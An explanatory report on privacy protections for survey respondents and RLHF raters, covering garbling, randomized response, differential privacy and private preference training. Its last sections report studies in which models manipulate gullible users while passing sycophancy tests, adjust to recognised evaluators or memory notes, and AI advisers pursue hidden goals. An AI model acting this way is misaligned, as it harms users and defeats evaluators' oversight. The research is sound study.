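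Blocking would remove this uncertainty. If the system picked in advance exactly five of each supervisor's 25 workers to record as complaining, a blameless supervisor would always have five complaints, and nine would mean that at least four were genuine. A supervisor who got hold of the answers could also work out that at least four of those nine people had accused him. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that blocking protects workers less if the data leak, and prefer independent flips where leaks are a serious danger.

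For the factory, the totals were more useful than any individual report. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that at least one worker reported threats in 72% of the 112 production teams, sexual harassment in 40% and physical harassment in 25%. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, they advised senior managers that firing every offender would be very costly and that changing existing managers' behaviour might cost less.

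They also concluded that victims were isolated, because a team with one worker reporting sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having another. If so, a firm that waited for a second complaint before investigating would miss most cases. But the interviews behind that figure covered only about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If the 7.7% rate held across a whole team, about four of its workers would be victims. A system that reached everyone might find a second complainant far more often.

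### Who still knows the true answer

Hard garbling requires somebody or something to receive the true answer before changing it, whereas with a spinner only the respondent ever knows what she meant by her answer. In Bangladesh, the interviewers received the true answers. They read workers a script promising that nobody else would ever know, "not even the researchers". Interviewers typed in codes that the researchers had assigned in advance. One interviewer did not follow the procedure, so the researchers dropped all 101 of that person's interviews.

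An employer that garbled answers to an online survey would face the same difficulty with machines, because the employee's real choice might survive in a browser log or on the server. An AI-led interview would leave it in the transcript. The list of people whose answers the system was going to change is also a risk, because anyone who had both the list and the results would know that every "yes" from someone not on the list was genuine.

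Boudreau and colleagues think an outside organisation can earn the trust that hard garbling needs by running the survey year after year. They say randomized response may be better in a one-off survey by strangers, even though people ignore the device, because respondents control the noise themselves. Everyone in the organisation, including managers, needs to know how the system works, according to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary of the experiment. A supervisor who doesn't know about the flips will take every "yes" at face value and may retaliate against people whose "no" was flipped.

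Like randomized response, hard garbling protects only the answer to a fixed question. Boudreau and colleagues asked workers who reported harassment under direct questioning whether they had also used the factory's internal channels. They couldn't ask this in the garbling groups, because asking only the workers who had said "yes" would have identified them. A firm faces the same limit with any follow-up question, such as when or where the harassment happened or who else saw it.

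Comments undo this protection, as they do with a spinner, because a "yes" that the system created has no complaint in the comment box. The firm could have a language model write comments for the changed answers, but those would be invented allegations against real people, and Martin would know which of the alleged events had actually happened.

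## Differential privacy and what it guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any output can depend on one person's data. It puts methods that work differently on one scale, such as a spinner set at p = 0.75 and a hard garbling system with a 20% flip rate. Both leave a manager unsure what a recorded "yes" means, but it is otherwise hard to tell which protects people better. Differential privacy also applies to charts, averages and rewritten comments.

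### The definition

Let M be a procedure that turns a set of answers into an output, with some randomness along the way. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 3 when ε is 1.1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the limit applies to decreases as well as increases.

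Nobody has settled what ε should be. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) cites suggestions from 0.01 to ln 3 (about 1.1). The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, though it spread this over many statistics.

According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), taking part changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is ln 3 and a manager starts with odds of 1 to 4 that an employee has a complaint, those odds can rise no higher than 3 to 4 and fall no lower than 1 to 12. These are the same 43% and 8% he reached with the spinner at p = 0.75.

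The guarantee holds whatever else the manager knows and however good his AI system is, because no further processing of the output can weaken it. Redaction offers no such guarantee, since next year's models may be able to identify the author of a masked comment even if this year's cannot.

*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) works out the odds for an employee who is asked whether she feels supported by her manager. The manager may retaliate if he thinks she said "no", and he knows that all her teammates said "yes". The company adds random noise to the number of "no" answers and sends him the result, so he has to guess whether the true number is 0 or 1. The last column of the table gives the typical size of the noise.

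| ε | Reports in 100 that make him think she said "no", if she said "yes" | The same, if she said "no" | Typical error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 14 people |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 2.8 people |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 0.7 people |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 0.4 people |

At ε = 0.1, a respondent risks almost nothing by being honest, but the reported count is typically off by 14, which makes it useless for a team of ten. At ε = 4, the count is nearly exact, but the manager can also guess her answer almost perfectly.

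*Differential Privacy* (2014) proposes an economic method for choosing ε, and a simple version of it applies to the van checker's decision. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Martin will cut her overtime even if she doesn't answer, because he suspects her anyway. A cut would cost her £2,000, so her expected loss is £40. If she answers and ε is ln 3, the chance can rise to at most 6%, which adds up to £80 to her expected loss. She expects a benefit worth £100 from answering, so she answers. If Martin already suspects her so strongly that the chance is 20%, answering with the same ε could add up to £800 to her expected loss, so she stays silent. Because the limit is a multiple of the risk a person already faces, it gives the least protection to people whose managers already distrust them.

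### Conclusions about a whole team

Differential privacy limits how much a report can change depending on whether a person answers and what she says. It doesn't limit what a manager learns from everybody else's answers. If a differentially private report shows that about 24 of the 40 people in dispatch have a serious complaint, the manager can conclude that any one of them probably has one, including people who never opened the survey. He would have reached nearly the same conclusion without any particular person's answer, so the guarantee holds for each of them. It still holds if he then cancels the whole department's overtime, even though they all suffer from it.

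A useful survey can't avoid this, since its purpose is to find out things like whether dispatch is unhappy. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about participants who thought of differential privacy as fake data. The noisy data still reveal the overall distribution, so people need to know that they may not be safe from inferences drawn from it.

The guarantee is also weaker for several people who give the same answer. If the nine people who sign the temperature logs all report the same thing, together they can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(9ε). At ε = ln 3 that factor is nearly 20,000, which amounts to no protection for them as a group.

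### Who adds the noise

Differential privacy can add noise at two points. With device-side noise (the local model), each respondent's phone, computer or coin randomises the answer before anyone else receives it. With collector-side noise (the central model), a trusted collector gathers the true answers and adds noise to the results it releases. *I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) sets out who could still learn an individual's true data in a typical system of each kind.

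| Who might learn it | Device-side noise | Collector-side noise |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of published charts | No | No |
| The collector's own analysts | No | Yes |
| Organisations the collector shares data with | No | Yes |
| Hackers who break into the collector's systems | No | Yes |
| Police with a court order | No | Yes |

An employer that runs an AI system on raw answers sees what the collector's analysts see, so only noise added on respondents' devices protects against it. Noise added by the collector protects staff from their employer only if the collector is a separate party, such as a survey firm, that never hands over the raw answers. The channel is then confidential, and respondents depend on the firm's discretion, but the reports leak less than ordinary averages would. For example, the subtraction that exposed one person's score when a colleague left would give the manager only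 a noisy estimate.

A company can also use collector-side noise to limit what its own staff can see. Cummings and colleagues mention that Uber set up such a system to stop its data analysts from looking up individual riders. An employer could do the same with its HR analysts, but whoever administers the database could still open it.

*Methods To Ensure Privacy Regarding Medical Data* (2022) notes that with differential privacy the real responses need not reach the server. This holds only if the respondent's device is trustworthy, so it doesn't hold on a company laptop that records keystrokes.

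Adding noise on each respondent's device reduces accuracy more than having the collector add it once, because every respondent's noise contributes to the error. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) report that the error is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of people. At ε = ln 3, a collector that adds noise once will typically miscount by 1.3 people, whether it surveys 40 or 4,000. If respondents randomize their own answers with spinners, the typical error is about 5 people among 40 and 55 among 4,000.

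NIST, the US standards agency, says that as a result the local model is useful only when the signal is strong. Apple uses it to estimate how popular emojis are, but the results are useful only for the most popular ones. A fault in the fridge logs that nine people know about is a weak signal by comparison.

Ted's blog post *Local vs. central differential privacy* lists a third setting, the distributed model, in which cryptography or an intermediary combines the answers so that nobody sees them individually. This can be nearly as accurate as using a trusted collector. Respondents have to trust that the parties running the system don't collude, which an employee may find harder to judge than a coin flip.

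### The spinner and garbling on one scale

With Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, an employee with a complaint is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one without, and an employee without a complaint is three times as likely to answer "no" as one with. This makes ε equal to ln 3, or about 1.1. In general, ε is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.2 at p = 0.9 and 0.4 at p = 0.6. The forced-response die, with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6, has an ε of ln 5, or about 1.6.

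The ε scale measures the method's effect separately from what the manager already believes. Respondents have less deniability in a department where complaints are common, but the spinner's ε is the same in every department.

Hard garbling has no finite ε. With a flip rate of 20%, a recorded "yes" is five times as likely for a person who answered "yes" as for one who answered "no". But a "no" is recorded for 80% of people who answer "no" and for nobody who answers "yes", so the ratio between those two probabilities is infinite. A looser version of differential privacy allows an exception of probability δ, which is normally tiny, but hard garbling would need a δ of 0.8.

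This may not matter for reports of harassment, because a worker rarely has anything to fear from proof that she didn't complain. The factor of 5 still limits how much a recorded "yes" can prove, whether the reader is an outsider or the supervisor.

But sometimes the critical answer is the safe one. If most of a team has agreed to report a supervisor, a leaked "no" shows who refused to join in. Which answers a garbling system should change also depends on the question's wording. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' question about feeling supported, "no" is the criticism, so the system would have to change "yes" answers to "no".

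The same arithmetic applies to how an organisation responds to a complaint. A firm adds noise to its behaviour if it audits Harbour Road after every complaint and also one time in five when there is none. An audit then raises Martin's odds that somebody complained by a factor of 5, but if there is no audit, he knows that nobody did.

### Twelve surveys a year

Many employers ask the same questions every month. Suppose an employee's true answer stays the same all year and she uses a fresh spin at p = 0.75 each time. Anyone who can link her twelve forms can take the answer she gave most often, which will be her true answer about 95% of the time. The two answers will tie about 4% of the time, and the majority will be wrong about 1% of the time.

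The limits for separate outputs add up. Twelve answers at ε = 1.1 have a total ε of 13.2, which in the worst case, when all twelve agree, lets the manager's odds change by a factor of about 531,000. In a typical year nine answers would be true and three false, and his odds would still rise by a factor of 729. If he was 20% sure at the start that she had a complaint, he would end up more than 99% sure.

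Twelve statements in one survey that all amount to "my manager is fair" reveal nearly as much as repeated forms from different months. A designer can prevent this by fixing a total ε for the whole form and dividing it among the questions. Dividing ln 3 among 20 questions leaves each spinner at p = 0.514, barely better than a coin toss, and even with 4,000 respondents the typical error on each question would be 29 percentage points. A trusted collector with the same total ε would typically miscount by 26 people per question, which is tolerable with 4,000 respondents but far too much with 40.

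Hard garbling loses its protection faster when each survey uses new random flips. A worker with a real complaint has a "yes" on record in every survey, whereas a worker without one has three in a row only 0.8% of the time. If 5.7% of workers have a complaint and all report it each time, 88% of those with three "yes" records have a real complaint, compared with 23% of those with a "yes" after one survey. An outside organisation that ran the survey every year to earn workers' trust, as Boudreau and colleagues suggested, would need to handle the flips carefully, or the protection would disappear over repeated surveys.

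The usual remedy is to randomise once and reuse the result. The employee spins in January, and her device stores the noisy answer and sends it each month until her true answer changes. Twelve copies of that answer reveal no more than one. Google's RAPPOR, which collected statistics from the Chrome browser, stored a noisy value in this way. It also added fresh noise to each report, because an unchanging set of noisy answers to many questions could be used to recognise the device.

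Reusing a spin makes it harder for an employer to see change, which is usually why it asks every month. If the device spins again whenever a respondent's true answer changes, a recorded switch from "no" to "yes" proves that her answer changed that month. If it never spins again, the survey will miss a new manager's effect on her. If it spins again at fixed times, say every January, the timing reveals nothing about her, but the survey may be up to a year out of date, and the privacy loss from twelve spins will still have added up after twelve years.

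Reusing answers also makes the results less accurate. Averaging twelve months of fresh spins would cut the typical error for a department of 40 from 14 points to 4, but with reused answers the error stays at 14 because the same noise recurs every month. The employer can't get the more accurate average without also collecting the information that exposes each person.

### Why comments are the hard case

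Modest noise can make a yes-or-no answer hard to tell from its only alternative, but a comment has an enormous number of alternatives. Under the strict definition, the probabilities that a complaint about the fridge logs and a complaint about the canteen coffee lead to any given output must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. If ε is small, the output can't reveal much about either complaint.

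Researchers have therefore built rewriting methods with much larger values of ε. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) shows how six of these methods rewrote a product review. The reviewer said that she had used the product once and that it had helped, and she asked for her name and email address to stay private. At ε = 10, one method returned nothing and another returned "I am being used by Asos." At ε = 1,000, one method returned the review almost word for word, another cut it to "I have used it", and a third produced unrelated phrases from a news website.

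The near-copy formally satisfies differential privacy, but a factor of e^1,000 is too large to give any practical protection. Methods also differ in whether ε applies to each word or to a whole sentence or text. A method that uses ε = 10 for each word of a 30-word comment guarantees only ε = 300 for the whole comment.

Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues propose testing the methods directly, by having an attacker choose which of several candidate texts a rewritten text came from. They found that methods with similar stated values of ε differed greatly in how often the attacker chose correctly. An employer comparing products should therefore ask how each performed against such an attack, with comments from one team as the candidates, and not rely on the advertised ε.

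Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *With Privacy, Size Matters*, tested rewriting methods on datasets of up to a million texts and found that dataset size affects the balance between privacy and usefulness. A small benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to a company-wide survey.

Rewriting also changes how a complaint sounds. Arnold (2026), in *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*, ran 9,691 English web documents through two differentially private rewriting methods with ε between 10 and 250 and counted 67 grammatical features before and after. Personal pronouns, direct questions and adverbs of place and time all became much rarer. The texts became less personal and persuasive, and more like neutral reporting. One method got closer to the original style as ε rose, while the other never recovered it, probably because its training on paraphrases had given it a style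 of its own.

Arnold measured grammar but not whether the facts survived, and an auditor would need the references to people, places and times in the van checker's comment. A manager reading a neutral paraphrase may also miss that the checker was upset.

Summaries can meet the definition more easily than rewritten comments can. Suppose a survey firm fixes a list of themes in advance, has a language model assign each comment to one theme, and adds noise to the count for each theme. At ε = ln 3, the typical error is about 2.6 comments per theme, which is small in a company of 4,000. A second model could then write up the results without weakening the guarantee, as long as it saw only the noisy counts. But if the model creates the themes after reading the comments, a heading such as "Friday van checks" could by itself identify the person who raised the topic. An ordinary AI summary doesn't limit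 one person's influence in this way, since a single comment can decide whether a topic appears.

A small ε also prevents employers from hearing about a problem that only one person has noticed, which is something they want from comments. If the courier firm's response to a comment has to satisfy ε = ln 3, her complaint can raise the chance of an audit by at most 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%.

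### Whether people understand it and say more

Differential privacy can make people more candid only if they believe it protects them, and few respondents will read a formula. Xiong and colleagues asked people to imagine using a health app that wanted 14 pieces of personal information. Those who read that differential privacy would protect them were more willing to let the company's server use sensitive facts, such as their medication, than those who read only about the benefits of sharing. Device-side noise gives stronger protection, but people didn't share more under it until the description said whether they had to trust the company. They then withheld 10.9% of the information under device-side noise and 13.6% under collector-side noise.

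Cummings and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They condensed 76 published descriptions of differential privacy into six and asked 1,208 people to imagine sharing their salary or medical records. None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share than when no privacy protection was mentioned.

The two experiments probably differ because Xiong and colleagues showed the description again to anyone who failed a comprehension question, and excluded anyone who failed at the end from the analysis. An employer can't exclude staff who didn't understand the privacy notice, so the second result is the better guide to the effect of a sentence on a survey's first page.

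The descriptions did change what people expected, often wrongly. Readers of one that said people "incur almost no risk" by joining had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers couldn't get at their data. That belief is correct only if the noise is added on the person's device, not by the collector, and like most of the published descriptions, this one didn't specify which. An employer that keeps the raw answers but labels a survey "protected by differential privacy" would invite the same mistake.

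People are more willing to answer honestly when they are told the actual risk. Nanayakkara and colleagues put their scenario of the retaliating manager to 963 people in the US. Some read a description that left out ε, and others read a written statement of how many reports in 100 would make the manager think they had said "no". The odds of being willing to answer honestly, or to take part if the survey was optional, were about 2.5 times as high in the second group. The researchers estimated that the odds of being willing more than halved as ε rose from 0.1 to 4, which weakens the protection.

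In the Michigan mail experiment, the stated risk of disclosure had no significant effect on its own. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' study, everyone had read that the manager might give them a bad review, assign them extra work or try to get them fired. They were sensitive to ε, as the decision model predicts when people have a particular harm in mind, though the manager was imaginary.

A third group saw five sample reports that the manager might receive if they answered honestly and five that the manager might receive if they didn't. This group understood the risk worst but was the most willing to share. So an employer that judged privacy notices by response rate might choose the most confusing one.

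Smart and colleagues tested labels, like those on food packaging, that list who can and can't see a person's data. Among 698 people, those who saw a label answered about one more question in five correctly than those who read only a standard description. People who felt they understood were hardly more likely to answer correctly. Participants trusted noise added on the device more, but made more mistakes about it, mainly because they didn't expect any system to keep data from the organisation that collects it.

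Some people object to having noise added to their answers. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose how heavily a spinner would disguise their answer to a very sensitive question. Three-quarters chose the most protection, but 20% chose the least, mainly saying they wanted to answer truthfully. People who refuse to give a forced "yes" in randomized response may feel similarly.

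In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025), Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues showed 721 people messages to a health chatbot, with a slider that replaced the text with increasingly private versions. People kept the original in 59.1% of choices and took the most private version in 2.3%, although as a group they described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They accepted more protection when the rewritten text read naturally. The researchers hadn't tidied the output, so better rewriting might persuade more people. Employees writing about a manager might also accept more protection, because they have more to fear than someone booking a doctor's appointment.

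An accurate privacy label for a staff survey would need separate lines for scores and comments. A firm might add noise to the scores on each respondent's phone but pass the comments to managers word for word. An employee told only that the survey was differentially private could reasonably think that both were safe.

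## Ratings used to train and test AI models

An employer that reads its survey results can notice when a department's scores look too good. AI developers feed raters' judgements into a training program, which can't distinguish sincere judgements from insincere ones. If raters misreport their opinions, the developer trains the model to give answers that the raters only pretended to like.

### How comparisons become scores

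In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows a rater two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers, and then trains the main model to give answers that score highly.

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, set it out. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores of two answers, and P the probability that a rater prefers A. Then

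P = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Solving for the difference between the scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. If raters split evenly, the two answers get the same score. If 60% prefer A, A scores 0.41 more than B, and if 90% do, it scores 2.20 more.

A dataset may contain only one judgement of each pair of answers, so the developer can't count what share of raters preferred each one. Instead, the developer trains the reward model to give the scores that make all the recorded choices together as likely as possible. The model therefore applies what it learns from one pair to similar pairs, and if raters hide a preference on one topic, that can affect the scores of answers on another.

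Cho and Sun also give a formula for the last step. In the ideal case, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by e^(η × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The developer chooses η, which controls how much training can change the model. Training can exaggerate a modest majority preference among raters. For example, if the model was equally likely to give A and B before training, η is 5, and 60% of raters prefer A, the trained model will choose A over B 88% of the time.

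Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula.

### Who can identify a rater

Hardly any raters are anonymous, since whoever pays them normally knows their names. But many work through platforms such as Prolific, which typically give researchers only an ID number. Ordinary users rate answers too. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses. A logged-in user makes that choice under her own account.

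Some researchers publish ratings along with detailed information about the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to talk to 21 language models and score the replies. An ID number links each person's conversations and scores to a survey profile. *Drift* (2025) reproduces one of these profiles as an example, and its quasi-identifiers include age band, gender, employment, education, marital status, religion, ethnicity, country and the rater's description of herself.

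The PRISM conversations cover abortion, religion, workplace disputes, intimate relationships and other subjects. The researchers checked the text for personal information, obtained consent and banned attempts to identify anyone, but they warn that the risk of re-identification remains.

A rater's number can stay linked to the person for years. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 of the PRISM raters two years later and, with the raters' consent, linked their new answers to their old profiles.

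Researchers who want AI systems to suit individuals collect even more information about raters. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that compiled their age, occupation, location, preferences and 100 recent queries into a profile, which they could edit. Other projects ask raters to explain their choices, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) required at least 12 words for each explanation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes training models to reproduce the way particular annotators explain their labels, and warns that these habits may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns.

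### Why fear does more damage than noise

Suppose a developer asks its contractors to compare two answers about whether its chatbot is safe for children. One answer is frank about the chatbot's past failures, the other is reassuring, and 60% of the contractors prefer the frank one.

The table compares two ways labels could go wrong. In the first, a computer flips a random quarter of all labels, as in randomized response. In the second, a quarter of the raters who prefer the frank answer choose the reassuring one because they are worried about their contracts.

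| | Recorded as preferring the frank answer | Score difference in favour of the frank answer | Chance of choosing the frank answer after training (η = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60% | +0.41 | 88% |
| Random quarter of labels flipped | 55% | +0.20 | 73% |
| Quarter of the frank answer's supporters hide it | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer one AI response and 40 prefer another. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, on average 15 votes move away from the preferred response and 10 move towards it, so the developer still sees a majority for it, but a smaller one of 55 to 45. If 15 of the 60 instead shade their ratings because they fear being identified, and no one shades the other way, the developer sees a 55 to 45 majority for the response most raters liked less.

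Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random shrinks a majority without reversing it. Shading reverses the majority once the share of its members who report the opposite of their view exceeds 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the majority's true share of raters. This threshold is one in eleven when 55% of raters prefer the frank answer, one in six when 60% do, and four in nine when 90% do. Fear can therefore reverse a majority most easily when raters are closely divided.

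Collecting more labels helps only against random flipping. With 1,000 independent raters, the frank answer would lose its majority to random flipping less than once in 1,000 attempts. If raters shade their ratings, it would win a majority less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the extra labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. A developer that flips labels on purpose can also recover the true 60% because it knows the flip rate, but it does not know how many raters are hiding their views.

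Contractors who fear being identified are probably less likely to hide a preference for the answer that flatters their client than a preference for the other answer. Their altered ratings would therefore favor the flattering answer instead of acting like random noise.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the usual approach to RLHF assumes that each preference has a stable true value and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. The available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, so a developer can't tell from them whether a rater's choice was sincere.

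### Whether raters shade their judgements

No published experiment appears to have compared raters' judgments of AI output with and without a credible promise that nobody could trace their answers. The closest evidence is about pay and instructions.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied crowd workers who labelled misogynistic hate speech in tweets. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about moral identity gave labels that agreed less with experts' labels. Drawing on interviews, the researchers argue that workers had to suppress their own values to give the labels the task rewarded. If so, people who depend on the work do report judgements they don't hold. But the link between moral identity and agreement with experts is a correlation, and workers with strong opinions may simply have labelled badly.

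The PRISM researchers warn that their paid participants may not have reported their preferences honestly, though they did not measure how many. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. This kind of error can reverse a result. They attribute it to raters having no settled opinion, forming one on the spot or reading the question differently, rather than to fear.

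Developers may encourage raters to shade their answers by choosing those who agree with experts. One team in *Ethics and Persuasion* relied on a "super group" of such annotators. A rater who knows that disagreeing could lose her the next job has a reason to guess the approved answer. Developers can select raters this way only if they can trace who gave which label.

Most raters have little to fear, since nobody will punish a contractor for preferring one recipe to another. The risk is greater when prompts concern politics or morals, or when raters judge a product of the company that pays them. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that choices on political and moral prompts could expose a rater to harassment or discrimination at work. A 60% majority would reverse if more than one in six of the raters in it reported the opposite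 preference. Ong and Weiss's students hid cheating far more often than that, but admitting misconduct is more dangerous than criticising a chatbot.

### Protecting labels during training

Several teams have tried to protect raters with differential privacy. Some of their methods protect a single label, others a whole record including the prompt, and others everything one rater contributed.

Protecting only the rater's choice of answer suits a paid rater who judges public prompts, but it does much less for a user who rates answers to her own questions. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about treatment for early-onset Parkinson's disease. His prompt could identify him even if nobody knew which answer he preferred.

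The simplest way to protect a label is randomized response, which flips some labels at random. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to raters' choices. Flipping each label with probability 0.25 gives ε = ln 3, the same as Warner's spinner at p = 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, loses less accuracy. For a given pair of answers, reversing the rater's choice changes the training step by a fixed amount in one known direction, so PrivDPO adds randomness only in that direction. At ε = 1, it pushes the model towards the rater's chosen answer 73% of the time, slightly harder than usual, and away from it the other 27%. The two pushes are sized so that their average equals the push from ordinary training, and the errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Flipping labels without a correction biases the average.

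The table shows results for a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 161,000 comparisons. The last column is the share of new comparisons on which the trained model's preference matched the rater's. Guessing would give 50%.

| Protection | ε | Matches the rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% |
| Single label, PrivDPO | 1 | 63.6% |
| Single label, randomized response | 1 | 60.3% |
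| Single label, PrivDPO | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| Single label, randomized response | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| Whole record, noise added to every training step | 16 | 55% |

PrivDPO at ε = 1 lowered performance by about one percentage point, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. In a stricter test, GPT-4.1 compared answers from models trained with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 and with ordinary DPO. It chose the PrivDPO model's answers in 48.7% of cases for Qwen, but only 40.2% for Pythia, another small model.

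The last row of the table may understate how well models can perform when whole records are protected. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports reasonable performance at ε of 2 or less, and significantly better results from newer ways of applying the noisy training steps than from the one in the table.

Cho and Sun train a private reward model and use it to pick among several answers written by an existing language model, without adding noise to the language model itself. Because the reward model is already private, picking answers causes no further privacy loss. On a two-billion-parameter Google model, their method beat earlier private methods at every value of ε they tried.

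Without protection, a trained model can leak its raters' choices. Jiang and colleagues simulated an attacker who already had the prompts and both answers and used the model to guess which answer each rater had preferred. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) gave the attacker an advantage of about 10 percentage points on the comparisons used in training, beyond what the attacker could have guessed without the model. With PrivDPO, which adds privacy protection, the advantage was close to zero.

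The developer needs the true labels to run PrivDPO, so the method doesn't protect contractors from the developer. That protection would require adding noise to the ratings on each contractor's own device, and the randomized response rows better show how much that noise would worsen the results.

Protecting all of a rater's labels is much harder than protecting one, because raters give many. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, the median rater made 67 comparisons. If randomized response were used to keep that rater's total ε at ln 3, each recorded label would match the rater's actual choice only 50.4% of the time.

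*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that with randomized response the error grows as each rater contributes more labels, although more data should normally help. The paper's alternative method averages each rater's influence on a training step, drops outliers and adds noise to what is left. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 raters contributing 50 labels each, and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model with the model before it had learned any preferences. At ε = 3, every private method lost more often than it won. At ε = 8, the new method won 63% of comparisons, but one rater's labels could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000.

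These experiments measured the drawbacks of protecting raters' privacy, but not whether protection makes raters more candid, because they used existing datasets whose raters had answered without it.

### When the model recognises its evaluator

A rater's judgement is less useful if the model can tell who is judging and adjust its answers to please that person. Models can probably recognise some evaluators, because people who test AI models often publish as much as the conference reviewers whom Claude Fable 5.2 identified. But an evaluator's prompt is usually much shorter than a review. The prompts in the PRISM dataset average 13 words.

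A model may also get clues from the user's account. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, quote the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. To avoid this, they ran nearly all their tests without such tools. Stevens found that Claude Opus 4.7 could name him from the standing instructions he gives Claude, even after he removed his location and some of his most identifying preferences.

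A model can adjust to a type of person without knowing anyone's name. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small open model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most users rewarded good advice, but a few, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging the harmful plan.

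Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so a developer might not notice the manipulation. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training and used other models to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

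The researchers planted the clues and simulated the users, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often this happens in deployed products. The clues were also about vulnerability, whereas a developer would worry more about a model that detected an expert and behaved better for her than for the public.

Kirk and colleagues have the best evidence from real people. They trained one model to look up each PRISM rater's ID number and adapt to that person's past ratings, and another on everybody's ratings pooled. The raters then talked to both, alongside a generic model and one given a written description of the rater, without knowing which was which. They preferred both models trained on ratings to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly ahead of the pooled one, so in this test most of the gain came from learning what raters in general reward. Training on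 ratings also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

Models can also adapt to a person through notes they keep between conversations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested AI agents that wrote themselves notes after sessions with a user and later graded mathematical proofs. Notes about rigour lowered the grades that all five models gave to 462 strong proofs. Notes about empathy raised the grades that both of Anthropic's Opus models gave to 538 flawed proofs. The result suggests that an evaluator's past remarks could influence how a model treats her later, although in this study the models did the grading. A developer can prevent this by switching off memory during tests.

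People may not notice when an AI system is steering them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. Ratings from these people would have rewarded the manipulation. The same paper cites mixed evidence on whether personal details make AI more persuasive. In debates, GPT-4 was more persuasive when it had information about its opponent, but tailoring political messages to individuals added little.

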